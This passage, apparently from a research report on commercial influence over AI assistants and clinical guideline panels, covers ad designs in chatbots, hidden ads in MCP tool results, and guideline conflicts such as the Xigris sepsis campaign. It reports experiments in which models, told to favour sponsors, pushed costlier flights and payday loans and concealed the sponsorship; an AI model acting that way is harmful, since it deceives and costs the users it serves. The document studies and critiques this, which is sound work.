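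Removing near-duplicates from training data is the most thoroughly tested of these guards, although it was tested for a different purpose. Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found that models trained on text without repeated passages reproduced memorised text about ten times less often. Deduplication should therefore reduce the influence of a press release that hundreds of sites have copied. It would do little against 250 articles that a language model has worded differently, and nothing to reduce the advantage of a famous shoe with thousands of genuine reviews. Nobody appears to have measured how much deduplication changes brand recommendations.

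Developers could check raters with the name swaps that work for testing assistants, giving them pairs of answers that differ only in the brand and seeing whether they favour one name. Human raters could also declare whether they work for a seller. Developers should probably limit how much of the data any one rater or contractor supplies, since the experiments by Baumgärtner and colleagues needed at least 1 percent of the comparisons. That figure comes from only two datasets, and smaller shares may not be safe. Automated raters need the same swaps but should be checked separately from human raters, because a single model may grade far more answers than any person. No published results show whether these proposals reduce bias toward a brand.

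The remaining guard is to test each new version of a model for brand preferences, which doesn't require knowing how a preference got in. The developer puts the same questions to the old and new versions and compares how often each brand comes up, using an ordinary paired test. The Osaka study shows that product choice can be tested on a large scale, although it compared different models at one time rather than successive versions of one model. With 123 disease–drug pairs, if the shift had a standard deviation of 30 points across pairs, the margin of error on the average shift would be about 5 points, which is small enough to detect a general drift towards expensive brands. A drift towards a single manufacturer might affect only two or three of the pairs, so detecting it would require a separate set of questions.

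Some changes between versions will be legitimate, such as when a generic has come onto the market or a manufacturer has withdrawn a product. The tester should list such events before looking at the results, since almost any shift is easy to explain afterwards. Recording only first choices can also hide a change. If one product already accounts for 97.5 percent of them, the model's preference for a rival may grow considerably before the rival ever comes first. Recording the second and third choices as well, or asking the model to choose between two named products, would show the change earlier.

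## Advertising and commissions inside the assistant

Sellers can influence an assistant from outside by publishing web pages or planting text in its training data. They can also pay its owner. The owner's design choices largely determine how much that money can affect recommendations.

### Five designs and the routes they leave open

The simplest design has no advertising. The assistant's owner earns money from subscriptions or fees, so it has no advertisers to please. The owner may still favor its own products or earn a commission when a user buys something, and banning ads doesn't stop the assistant from retrieving promotional pages.

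In another design, separate software picks an ad and shows it below the answer. The model never receives the ad's text, so the text can't sway it as drug ads swayed models in the Mount Sinai experiment. But the ad software has to read the conversation to find a matching ad, so some answers bring in more ad revenue than others. If a runner complains of a sore knee, an answer about cushioned shoes attracts shoe ads, while one recommending two weeks' rest probably attracts none.

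That difference in value can slowly affect the assistant's answers through updates. Suppose an owner tests a new version of its model that brings in 2 percent more advertising revenue because it mentions products more often. If revenue counts in the decision, the owner will probably release it. Twenty such updates would raise revenue by almost half. The assistant would then suggest buying things far more often, even though no advertiser had asked for anything and the model had never seen an ad. To prevent this, the owner would have to keep revenue figures away from the people and automated tests that determine which versions are released.

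A third possibility is to put the ad's text in the model's input, or to let the model write the advertising into its answer. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (2026) describes proposed auctions in which sellers bid for a place in individual paragraphs, and others in which they bid on the probability of each next word. Word-by-word bidding biases the whole answer towards whoever pays. A label on such an answer helps little, because the reader has no unpaid text to compare it with.

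Instead of showing an ad, an operator can also tell the model in the system prompt to favour sponsors. This keeps advertisers' own claims out of the model's input, but payment then directly influences the recommendation, and users see neither the instruction nor an ad.

The assistant's owner earns a commission only when a user buys. Even if the model has no information about the payments, they can affect the ranking rule or determine which sellers get into the product feed. Charging every seller the same percentage removes the reason to favour one seller, but the owner still earns more from expensive products. A flat fee per sale also removes the incentive to favour expensive products, leaving only the incentive to recommend buying over not buying.

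OpenAI's Instant Checkout, announced in September 2025, let people buy products inside ChatGPT and charged the merchant a fee. OpenAI promised that the fee would not affect which products ChatGPT showed. But when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT could take into account whether they offered Instant Checkout. OpenAI said this was for users' convenience, which may well have been true. It has since moved towards merchants' own checkout pages.

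### What the companies do and promise

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, for adults in the United States on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan, Go. In its launch announcement, *Test af annoncer i ChatGPT* (2026), the company promised "answer independence", saying that ads do not influence answers and always appear separately, with a label. During the test it also kept ads away from health and politics, so a question about blood-pressure drugs should not have brought up a drug ad.

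ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* (October 2026) reports a total of 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers. That month the company also introduced visual ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image, according to its *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). In November it signed deals with two advertising-technology firms, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*.

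OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, describes a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" and recommends a starting bid of $3 to $5 per click. OpenAI doesn't publish the formula, but such auctions usually multiply each bid by a relevance score. A shoe company that bids $3 with a score of 1 would beat a watch company that bids $5 with a score of 0.5, and would pay $2.50, just enough to match the watch company's weighted bid. Advertisers can also have the system optimize for purchases or other results instead of clicks.

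EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that OpenAI runs ChatGPT's ads on different models and code from those that produce its answers. One language model reads the conversation and nominates ads, an auction sets their placement and price, and another model writes a neutral introduction for each ad. This separation stops an ad from changing the answer above it, but it does not limit which metrics OpenAI considers when it updates the answering model. Some users may also mistake the model-written introductions for ChatGPT's own opinion.

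Google has put ads in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, on desktop since May 2025. Maier and colleagues note that it had added eleven more countries by December. Google matches these ads to both the search and the summary, so what the summary mentions affects which ads can run. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said there were no plans for ads in the Gemini chatbot. In May 2026, *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* found that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all documented labelled ads separate from the generated text but no paid insertions within it.

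Perplexity, an AI search company, began selling sponsored follow-up questions in late 2024, but the *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that it was phasing out ads because executives feared that users would stop trusting its answers. Anthropic announced the same month that Claude would remain free of ads and of product placements that users had not asked for, and said it would explain its reasons if it ever had to revisit the decision. Anthropic also wants Claude to help people find and buy products, so a commission remains possible. Other companies that build assistants on Claude can give it their own instructions about sponsors.

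OpenEvidence (2024) promises clinicians that its answers and its ads come from "fully unconnected systems" and that advertisers "will never be able to influence" the answers. The policy that follows, dated August 2024, lets the company change its terms at any time and at its sole discretion. It also permits contextual advertising, which normally means ads chosen to suit what the reader is looking at. If OpenEvidence matches ads to questions, some information has to pass from one system to the other. That alone wouldn't let advertisers influence the answers, but it would make "fully unconnected" an exaggeration.

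### Which promises outsiders can check

Anyone can see where ads appear and whether they are labeled. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) reports that an audit by Friedler, Lurie, Metaxa and a colleague found that ChatGPT shows its ads below the response, separate from the generated text. Outsiders can also check whether ads appear with health questions by asking many such questions. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) discusses a large analysis of who gets the ads.

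Answer independence is harder to verify, but one useful test is possible because OpenAI lets users of the free plan turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages a day. A tester could ask the same shopping questions on accounts with ads on and accounts with ads off, then compare the answers. Detecting a small shift would take thousands of answers and therefore many accounts, and the tester would have to assume that both groups of accounts use the same model. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

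Even if accounts with and without ads give the same answers, revenue could have gradually influenced the model itself through updates, tilting the answers for both. OpenAI says it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user, but only someone with access to its release decisions could confirm that revenue played no part. OpenAI also reported in March that ads had not affected measures of consumer trust. This is weak evidence of independence, because users who can't detect a tilt have no reason to lose trust.

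OpenEvidence is harder to test because clinicians can't switch its ads off. A tester could still compare how often it recommends a drug before and after an advertising campaign begins. But campaigns often follow a new approval or trial, which would be a good reason for recommendations to change, so the test would need similar drugs without campaigns for comparison.

### Whether free access justifies the risk

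The argument for advertising is that someone has to pay for the computers. In *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), OpenAI credits ads with helping to keep a free tier available to more than a billion weekly users. Many of them could not afford a subscription, and their realistic alternative to an assistant with ads may be a weaker one or none. Users can also ignore an ad below an answer more easily than a bias within it.

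Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who left OpenAI as the ads began, replied in *The New York Times* that advertising and exclusion are not the only options. Hitzig didn't object to ads as such and expected the first version to follow OpenAI's principles, but worried that a growing advertising business would later give the company strong incentives to override its own rules while it held an unprecedented record of people's private thoughts. Hitzig suggested having businesses that profit from AI subsidise free access, or placing advertising under independent oversight with binding powers.

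Others doubt that the rules can work even now. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* questions whether a model can reliably recognise sensitive topics among billions of personal questions, and how users could trust a model trained to earn advertising revenue. OpenAI has not said it trains ChatGPT that way. Battelle (2026), in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, compares the harmless-looking launch to Google's and Facebook's, and points out that OpenAI reserved the right in its announcement to add new formats, objectives and buying models. But OpenAI also promised in the same announcement that answers would always remain independent, and it can change the formats without breaking that promise.

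The revenue figures support both sides. In August 2026, OpenAI was earning advertising revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, or less than a dollar per weekly user. At that level, advertisers have limited power over the company, but the company has a strong reason to earn more per user, which is the pressure Hitzig described.

### What models do when told to favour a sponsor

None of these companies has announced that it instructs its own assistant to favour sponsors, but any business that builds on their models can give that instruction. In a flight-booking experiment of April 2026, Wu and colleagues gave 23 models a mild instruction to favour sponsors, and 18 of them favoured the sponsored airline more than half the time. The sponsored ticket from New York to Mumbai cost $1,200 to $1,500, while the other cost $500 to $699. Rewording the instruction made no significant difference.

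The table gives results for five of them. The middle column covers conversations in which the user asked to book another airline and the model brought up the sponsored one. The last column comes from a separate test in which people short of money asked for advice and the model had instructions to promote two payday lenders if it believed this necessary for the user's benefit.

| Model | Recommended the dearer flight | Did not disclose the sponsorship | Promoted a payday lender |
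|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast (xAI) | 83% | 37% | over 60% |
| Qwen 3 Next (Alibaba) | 70% | 69% | up to 100% |
| GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | 50% | 89% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 37% | 70% | over 60% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus (Anthropic) | 28% | 98% | 0–1% |

No developer did well on every measure. Claude almost never promoted the lenders, but it had the worst disclosure record of the five. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick left out the sponsorship in 86 percent of cases on average. When poorer customers could afford neither ticket, DeepSeek-V3.1, answering without reasoning, recommended the more expensive flight in 48 percent of cases. The developers have since released newer models, which may behave better or worse.

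On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1 percent of customers presented as well off and 48.6 percent of those presented as poor. The gap was 62 points for DeepSeek-R1. The paper gives Gemini 3 Pro's rate for poorer customers as 27 percent in one place and 0 in another, but both are far below its 74 percent for richer ones. Part of the difference may come from the travellers' reasons for flying, since the surgeons and lawyers were going to concerts or on holiday, while the warehouse and fast-food workers had urgent problems at home.

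A follow-up experiment separated these factors by stating how much money the user had. When Maier and colleagues repeated it with GPT-3.5, the sponsored rate rose from 10–15 percent for users with $500 to about 90 percent for users with $200,000. Raising the website's commission from 1 to 20 percent changed the rate by at most 7 percentage points. Since telling this model about a bigger commission had little effect, the danger lies more in what the operator instructs the model to do because of the commission.

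Wu and colleagues dispute the defence that the models did what the operator asked, because the instruction was only a suggestion and models varied widely in how they responded to it. The defence is weakest for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini, which usually recommended the sponsored flight more often when told to act only in the customer's interest, in many cases more than 90 percent of the time. An operator therefore can't assume that telling a model to put customers first will cancel out an instruction about sponsors.

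Maier and colleagues found similar behaviour in ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. The open models promoted a payday lender in 958 of 1,000 replies and the OpenAI models in all 200. These counts include any reply that mentioned a payday loan, even as a warning. The team estimated that this inflated the result by less than 2 percent, but they based the estimate on only 30 replies, too few to rule out an error several times larger. The figures on concealed sponsorship are less reliable, because one judging model labelled 33 percent of the same 1,000 replies as concealing it and another labelled only 5 percent.

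### What one extra sentence can save

Maier and colleagues also tested whether users could protect themselves by adding a sentence to their request. The table shows how often the models then recommended the sponsored flight.

| Added request | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
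| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Asking for a neutral comparison table first worked best, but the request also included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. An instruction to pick the cheapest, without the table, brought the open models down to 2.4 percent, so the table may have contributed little. A runner choosing shoes has no such simple rule, and a table can leave out the feature that matters. Nobody has shown that the method works as well when quality is hard to measure.

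For flights, the saving is easy to estimate. The midpoints of the fare ranges are $1,350 and $600, so a user who takes the sponsored flight loses $750. If r is the share of users who get that recommendation, then:

average loss per user = r × ($1,350 − $600)

This comes to about $352 at 46.9 percent and $7.50 at 1.0 percent. The calculation assumes that every user follows the advice, that the flights are equally good apart from price, and that everyone who doesn't get the sponsored recommendation buys the cheaper ticket. If only half the users follow the advice, both losses halve. The 46.9 percent rate also depends on the judging model. The highest rate from the three judges, 71 percent, would make the loss about $530.

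At a 10 percent commission, the website would earn $135 on the sponsored ticket, much less than the extra $750 the customer pays. A user who knows about the added sentence can avoid that loss, but most people have no reason to suspect they need it. The sentence is also not much help to someone in financial trouble who has just received a lender's name. In that case, Maier and colleagues see the model's safety training as the only remaining protection.

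### Ads that only the assistant reads

An assistant that carries out tasks as an agent, such as comparing prices or booking a trip, often gets its information from other companies' software tools. Many of these tools connect to assistants through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A tool can return an ad along with its results, so an assistant may receive ads even if its owner accepts no advertising.

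In November 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues contacted 101,363 openly accessible MCP servers and found evidence of ads on 579, or 0.57 percent. This is a minimum, since they could not examine servers that require a login. They also found 173 advertising networks that target agents. On about half of the 226 servers that returned ads, however, the tool's provider had inserted them itself. Many were affiliate links, which earn the provider a commission if someone buys. Such a link shows a conflict of interest but not that the provider changed the results, since the product may have been a good match anyway.

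Only 9.3 percent of the 6,499 ads carried an explicit sponsored label, and 64.9 percent of the links hid their destination. When the researchers added an intention to buy to the same question, the tools often returned different ads, but the labelling stayed the same. Providers may even lose money by labelling ads, because earlier experiments found that agents are less likely to choose an item labelled as sponsored. The researchers did not track whether the ads reached assistants' answers, so the study doesn't show how many users received a recommendation because of one.

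The model may drop a paid result's label while writing its answer. Pouryousef and colleagues therefore propose that each paid result carry standard fields for the advertiser, the commercial relationship, why it was selected and the link's destination. The assistant's software could display these fields regardless of what the model wrote. Dishonest providers could leave the fields blank, but the software could catch some of them by checking links for known affiliate codes.

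### The medical journals' rule

Medical journals have long had the same conflict of interest, since many depend on advertising from companies whose products they write about. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many journals follow, advises that advertising must not influence editorial decisions. It also says that best practice is not to sell ads meant to run next to editorial content on the same product. Such a placement could make the ad look like an endorsement, and selling it would give the journal a reason to publish articles that attract advertisers.

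Advertising in assistants works almost the opposite way, because sellers pay to appear next to conversations about what they sell. An assistant that followed the editors' rule could still show ads, but not for a product that its answer discusses. Under an answer comparing blood-pressure drugs, it might advertise a medical conference. The ad software would have to read the finished answer and block ads for any product named in it, which is technically simple. Following the rule would probably be expensive, since an ad is worth most to a seller when someone is choosing between its product and a rival's.

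## What went wrong on clinical guideline panels

Medical journals also publish clinical guidelines, and keeping advertisements apart from articles does little good if the experts who wrote a guideline take money from drug makers. A medical society or public agency typically convenes a panel of one or two dozen specialists, who choose which questions to answer, collect the trials, grade the evidence and agree on what doctors should do. Researchers have studied panel members' financial ties for more than twenty years, so these panels are the best-documented case of commercial interests close to a source of widely followed advice.

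A clinical guideline reaches a whole specialty at once, under the name of a body that doctors trust, while a drug maker's sales representative has to persuade doctors one at a time, and they know who pays the representative. Hospitals may measure their staff against the guideline, and AI clinical assistants draw on the same professional-society publications. The sums can be large even for one drug. In 2006 the Sun Journal reported that the US had about 750,000 cases a year of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and that treatment with Eli Lilly's drug Xigris cost $6,800. If a guideline led doctors to give Xigris to one more patient in a hundred, Lilly would sell about $51 million more of it a year.

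### How much money guideline authors receive

Researchers can measure many of these ties by looking up guideline authors in public databases of company payments. *Industry relationships among authors of U.S. Clinical Practice Guidelines in cardiology* (Purkayastha, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to 41 guidelines and scientific statements. *Evaluation of Financial Conflicts of Interest and Quality of Evidence* (Shigeta, Murayama and colleagues, 2023) examines the American Diabetes Association's 2021 guideline. *Financial conflicts of interest among authors of clinical practice guidelines for diabetes* (Murayama, 2024) and *Pharmaceutical industry payments to authors of neurology clinical practice guidelines in Japan* (Murayama and Senoo, 2024) cover Japan. The Canadian figures come from *Reporting of financial conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* (Shnier,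 Lexchin and colleagues, 2016), which relied only on guideline authors' own declarations.

| Guidelines | Authors | Share with industry money | Total | Missing from declarations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cardiology, 2014–2020 | 578 | 29% | $16.8 million | 46 of the 102 authors with payments close to publication declared nothing |
| US diabetes, 2021 | 25 | 48% | $22.9 million, mostly for research | One research payment of over $10,000 |
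| Japanese diabetes, 2019 | 135 | 96% | $23.1 million | 48 of the 55 authors who declared nothing had received money |
| Japanese neurology, 2016–2020 | 284 | 83% | $14.0 million | Not examined |
| Canada, 28 guidelines, 2012–2013 | 350 | 47% of declarations | Not available | Not examined |

The gap between Japan and US cardiology is probably larger than it looks, because the US database includes meals and the cardiology study covered seven years, while the Japanese figures cover five years and only fees for lectures, consulting and writing. The US diabetes figure is also misleading. The database covered only 15 of the 25 authors, and 12 of those 15 had received something in the previous three years. Research funding made up $21 million of the total, and it usually pays for trials rather than going to the author personally.

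A few people receive most of the money. In US cardiology, 38 authors received 88 percent of it. In a typical cardiology guideline, about a fifth of the authors had received payments within two years of publication, but in six of the 26 guidelines examined, more than half had. In Japanese neurology, all ten chairs received payments. The chairs and vice-chairs received about $118,000 each on average, compared with about $45,000 for the other authors.

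A payment may be missing from a declaration because the author broke the rules or because the rules did not require it. Both Japanese societies let authors leave out fees below 500,000 yen, or about $4,700, per company per year. An author could take slightly less than that from each of ten companies, almost $47,000 in a year, and correctly declare nothing. The American Diabetes Association asked only about payments in the year before publication. Eight authors had received payments in that year, and twelve had over three years. In US cardiology, 28 of the 46 authors who declared nothing had received more than $250. The other 18 had received $250 or less, perhaps as a few meals that they didn't think of as a financial tie.

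*Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* (Bindslev, Schroll and colleagues, 2013) found that 135 of the 254 people who wrote 45 Danish guidelines had conflicts of interest. Only one guideline included a statement about them, and it covered three people.

Who paid an author also matters more than the total paid. Shnier and colleagues found that in 15 of the 28 Canadian guidelines, at least one author had ties to the maker of a patented drug that the guideline recommended as a first choice. Of the 48 authors who worked on more than one of these guidelines, 20 did not declare the same interests each time. Some may have formed new ties in between, and journals differ in what they ask authors to declare.

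Many of the organisations that appoint the panels take industry money too. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Campsall, Colizza and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 95 organisations and reviewed their websites. Sixty-three percent received money from drug, device or similar companies. Of their 290 guidelines, 40 percent disclosed such ties among panel members, but only four, or 1 percent, disclosed the organisation's own. A reader could therefore see that every panel member had declared no conflicts without learning that the society behind the guideline took money from the drug's maker.

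### Where a company can influence a guideline

Companies can exert influence before a panel exists, when an organisation decides which conditions need a guideline. A company with a new drug for a neglected condition gains if doctors start to see the condition as urgent. Companies can then influence who is chosen for the panel. *The Infectious Diseases Society of America Lyme guidelines*, a critical account of one panel, quotes a pharmaceutical marketing textbook that advises companies to find "national and regional influencers" who can, among other things, "help draft treatment guidelines". A company that follows this advice has relationships with potential members before anyone forms a panel.

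The members then weigh the evidence. They have little room for judgment when several large trials agree, but much of medicine has no such trials. Shigeta and colleagues found that 93 percent of the diabetes guideline's 471 recommendations encouraged a treatment or test, and that about a third of the 471 rested on low-quality evidence or expert opinion. In that third, a small preference for one company's product can decide what the panel recommends.

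Funding for the host organisation influences the panel more indirectly. The organisation's staff can know which sponsor keeps it running even if no panel member receives a payment. After publication, a company can also pay to promote the recommendations that suit it, so doctors hear far more about those than about the rest of the guideline.

### The sepsis guidelines and Xigris

Lilly's involvement in the sepsis guidelines illustrates nearly all of these points. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Lilly's drug drotrecogin alfa (Xigris) in 2001, mainly because it improved 28-day survival in a single trial. Half of the agency's advisers had wanted a second trial first. Sales then fell far short of forecasts.

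Three physicians at the US National Institutes of Health, Peter Eichacker, Charles Natanson and Robert Danner, described what followed in a *New England Journal of Medicine* article, *Surviving sepsis* (2006). A blog post, *The Latest Stealth Marketing Story* (2006), reproduces long passages of it, and Eichacker and Natanson returned to the case in *Medical Guidelines and Performance Measures* (2008). In 2002 Lilly hired a public relations firm, which developed a three-part plan. The first part was ordinary marketing to doctors. The second was to spread the message that hospitals were rationing Xigris because of its price, and Lilly gave $1.8 million to a task force on the ethics of rationing. The third was the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, intended to raise awareness of sepsis and build momentum for treatment guidelines.

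The campaign assembled a panel in June 2003 and published its guidelines the following March. Lilly had provided more than 90 percent of the funding by then, and many participants had ties to the company. The panel gave Xigris a grade of B, while antibiotics and intravenous fluids got a D or an E. The grades reflected the type of evidence, and no one had run randomised trials of antibiotics for sepsis because few doctors would withhold them from a dying patient. A disputed drug with one favourable trial therefore outranked treatments that nobody doubted. Applying the grading system correctly could produce this result, so the choice of system mattered as much as anyone's judgment of the drug.

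A supplement to the guidelines left out a newer trial, which researchers had stopped early because the drug was unlikely to show a benefit. The trial also confirmed that the drug increased serious bleeding. At least 11 medical groups endorsed the guidelines, according to KPBS's *Report Lilly promoted drug under false pretenses* (2006). The Infectious Diseases Society of America declined to endorse them. When another specialist mentioned this refusal in an invited editorial, the journal that had published the guidelines removed the passage.

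Lilly also funded the campaign's next stage. The campaign turned selected recommendations, including the one for Xigris, into "bundles", checklists that hospitals could use to measure their care. It promoted the bundles at workshops, sought the cooperation of the main US hospital accreditation body and lobbied state governments to adopt them. If it had succeeded everywhere, a doctor who did not give Xigris could have lowered the hospital's score.

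Lilly replied that funding the campaign was proper. In a statement reported by the trade magazine MM+M, the company said that the campaign had worked independently and that Lilly had no role in the guidelines' content beyond paying for the initiative. Eichacker also had a position to defend, because he had voted against approving Xigris when he was an FDA adviser. Nobody has shown that Lilly's money changed a particular member's assessment, and Eichacker and Natanson accept that many contributors sincerely wanted to save lives. But the company's plan and its share of the funding are well documented, and they show that the guideline began as part of a marketing effort.

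The effort had limited commercial success. MM+M reports that Xigris sales fell 16 percent in the first half of 2006, to $98 million. Lilly withdrew the drug worldwide in 2011, after a new trial found that it did not reduce deaths. The only large trial completed by 2003 had been favourable, so the withdrawal doesn't prove that the panel was biased then. But a panel less dependent on Lilly might have waited for the second trial that half of the FDA's advisers had asked for.

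### The opioid guidance that the WHO withdrew

In the opioid case, the money went through other organisations, and the evidence of influence is weaker. The World Health Organization (WHO) issued guidance on national opioid policies in 2011 and guidelines on treating children's persistent pain in 2012. In May 2019 two members of the US Congress, Katherine Clark and Hal Rogers, published a report accusing Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin, of shaping both documents.

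*Clark, Rogers release report exposing Purdue Pharma's corrupting influence* (Katherine Clark's office, 2019) alleges that the 2011 document repeated Purdue's claim that fewer than 1 percent of patients become dependent, that the 2012 document set no maximum dose of strong opioids for children, and that Purdue had funded organisations and individuals who took part in the preparatory work. The full report (Katherine Clark's office, 2019) traces one of these links to a pain-policy group at the University of Wisconsin that was also an official WHO collaborating centre. The group accepted more than $1.6 million from Purdue between 1999 and 2010, and its 2000 guideline became the basis for the WHO's 2011 document.

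According to the same report, industry-funded organisations also took part in a 2007 survey of experts that the WHO used to decide which pain guidelines it needed. Influence at this stage is especially hard to detect later, because checking the members of the final panel doesn't reveal who helped to choose its subject.

The WHO withdrew both documents in June 2019 but has explained the decision in two ways. Its *Statement on pain management guidance* (2019) cites concerns about "perceived conflicts of interest" among some of the experts, along with advice that no longer reflected the science. The formal notice, quoted in Retraction Watch's *WHO formally retracts opioid guidelines that came under fire* (2020), puts new evidence first and adds that withdrawal would also address any conflicts of interest. The WHO did not accept in either explanation that Purdue had influenced the text.

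Palliative-care organisations rejected the accusations. They wrote in IDPC's *Joint Position Statement on the decision by WHO to withdraw guidance documents* (2019) that the guidelines were "not commercially initiated, funded or influenced" and that nobody from the two congressional offices had asked for their side. Some had an interest in saying so, because the report had named them. But Clark and Rogers inferred the influence from payments and from the resemblance between the WHO's text and Purdue's marketing. Doctors who wanted better pain relief for the dying could have written similar sentences without any money from Purdue.

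Withdrawing the documents also had a downside, because discarding a guideline over suspect funding can deprive patients of its sound advice. The WHO said in its statement that access to pain medication was very low in poorer countries. The World Medical Association's *WMA Resolution on the Revocation of WHO Guidelines on Opioid Use* (2019) objects that the WHO acted without consulting the medical community and left doctors without support in countries that have no rules of their own.

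### The 2025–2030 US dietary guidelines

The latest Dietary Guidelines for Americans show how much can depend on which experts a government relies on. They are not clinical guidelines, but the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, estimates that the federal programmes and standards they shape reach at least one in four Americans. An advisory committee of 20 scientists prepared a report for the new edition, but the departments of health and agriculture rejected more than half of its recommendations and relied on a new scientific report instead. The guidelines, published on January 7, 2026, emphasise protein, meat and full-fat dairy.

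Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had promised a panel with no conflicts of interest (Genetic Literacy Project, *Despite ‘no conflicts of interest’ pledge, several of Kennedy’s dietary advisors have*, 2026). The new dietary guidelines report listed nine scientific reviewers and their interests. The National Memo's *RFK's Nutrition Guidelines Advisory Board Rife With Conflicts Of Interest* counts six with financial ties to companies or groups that had a direct stake. Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine's *New Dietary Guidelines Were Written by Authors With Strong Ties* (2026) counts at least seven with ties to industry, and names the National Cattlemen's Beef Association, the National Dairy Council and the National Pork Board among the funders. *The New York Times* counted five out of ten experts. The number depends on who is included and what is considered a tie, but it was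 at least half in every count.

The health department answered that all the experts had disclosed their interests. Its spokesperson told Daily Kos (*RFK Jr.'s new food guidelines smell a little rotten*) that two outside reviewers without conflicts had also examined each scientific review. U.S. Right to Know (2023), a research group that investigates the food industry, judged that 9 of the 20 members of the committee these experts displaced also had medium- or high-risk conflicts with food, drug or weight-loss companies.

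The guidelines only partly favor the meat and dairy industries. In *PCRM sues government to cancel the 2025-2030 Dietary Guidelines* (Nestle, 2026), the nutrition scholar Marion Nestle praises the advice to eat real food and limit ultra-processed products, but considers the advice to double protein unsupported. Nestle also points out that the guidelines encourage more foods rich in saturated fat while keeping the old limit of 10 percent of calories from it. The Physicians Committee sued in August 2026 to have the guidelines withdrawn, alleging that industry insiders had illegally influenced them. The committee has its own interest in the outcome because it promotes plant-based diets. The reviewers' ties are on record, but a government that already wanted to recommend more meat might have picked them because they agreed, in which case their funding would not have changed the advice.

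### Whether ties change recommendations

Critics investigated these guidelines because something looked wrong, so the cases can't show how often industry ties affect recommendations in general. For that, researchers have to compare many guidelines. Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020), in *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines*, a systematic review in the *BMJ*, combined four studies covering 86 guidelines. They calculated a relative risk:

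relative risk = share of guidelines with conflicts that favour the product ÷ share of guidelines without conflicts that favour it

In the review, guidelines by authors with financial conflicts were 26 percent more likely to favour a drug or device than guidelines by authors without them (relative risk 1.26, 95 percent confidence interval 0.93 to 1.69). Combined with another figure in the review, this implies that roughly 53 percent of the first group were favourable, compared with 42 percent of the second. But the interval runs from 7 percent less likely to 69 percent more likely, so it is unclear from the guidelines alone whether there is any difference.

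Combining the guidelines with editorials, literature reviews and the reports of committees that advise drug regulators gave the same estimate, 1.26, with a narrower interval of 1.09 to 1.44. The team had not planned this analysis. The most precise estimate comes from 17,816 individual votes on such advisory committees, where members with financial conflicts were 14 percent more likely to support approval, with an interval of 7 to 21 percent. Votes allow a closer comparison than guidelines because members with and without ties can vote on the same drug.

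Undeclared payments probably hide part of the difference between conflicted and independent authors. In Nejstgaard and colleagues' review, 11 of the 21 studies relied entirely on what authors had disclosed. In those studies, an author with an undeclared consulting contract counts as independent, which makes the two groups look more alike than they are.

#### When companies hire the leading experts

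Most of the studies compared guidelines on different drugs or different patients. A very good new drug can attract both industry-funded research and favourable recommendations, so the two would be correlated even if money influenced nobody. Companies also choose whom to pay. Suppose 60 of 100 specialists believe from the trials that a drug works, and its maker hires 40 of those 60 as speakers. All 40 paid specialists would recommend the drug, but only 20 of the 60 unpaid ones would. The relative risk of recommending it would be 3, even though payment had changed nobody's mind.

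Leading experts are particularly likely to have such ties because companies want them to run trials, which is also how they come to know the drugs best. Payments can also come after a guideline is published. Purkayastha and colleagues counted these partly because writing a guideline raises an author's standing, which can bring in speaking and consulting work. The prospect of that work might influence an author who has not yet been paid.

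Other effects could make the measured difference too small. If a respected member with industry ties wins over colleagues who have none, everyone on the panel supports the drug, and a comparison of paid and unpaid members finds no difference. Even a panel with no industry ties may rely on trials that the manufacturer designed and paid for. The role of members with conflicts may also matter more than their number, but none of the studies in the review had the data to compare chairs with ordinary members.

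The fairest comparison is between guidelines on the same treatment. Two studies in the review each compared one such pair, and in both pairs only the guideline whose authors had financial conflicts favoured the treatment. One pair concerned efalizumab, a drug for psoriasis. Two pairs are too few to generalise from, and *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline*, a guide for doctors published in 2023, still calls the extent of the conflicts' influence uncertain.

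Interests other than money may also matter. In a study of 12 guidelines on breast cancer, panels that included a radiologist were about twice as likely to recommend routine screening (relative risk 2.10, interval 0.92 to 4.77). Radiologists earn income from screening, but they also see the tumours it finds. Data from 12 guidelines can't show which of these explains the difference, or even that the difference is real.

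Campsall and colleagues examined whether organisations with more safeguards issue different advice. Each additional procedure for managing conflicts of interest was associated with 9 percent fewer recommendations in favour of patented products and 32 percent more against them, and both differences were statistically significant. This does not prove that the safeguards caused the caution, because organisations that adopt many safeguards may already be more sceptical of new drugs.

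## How guideline panels limit conflicted members

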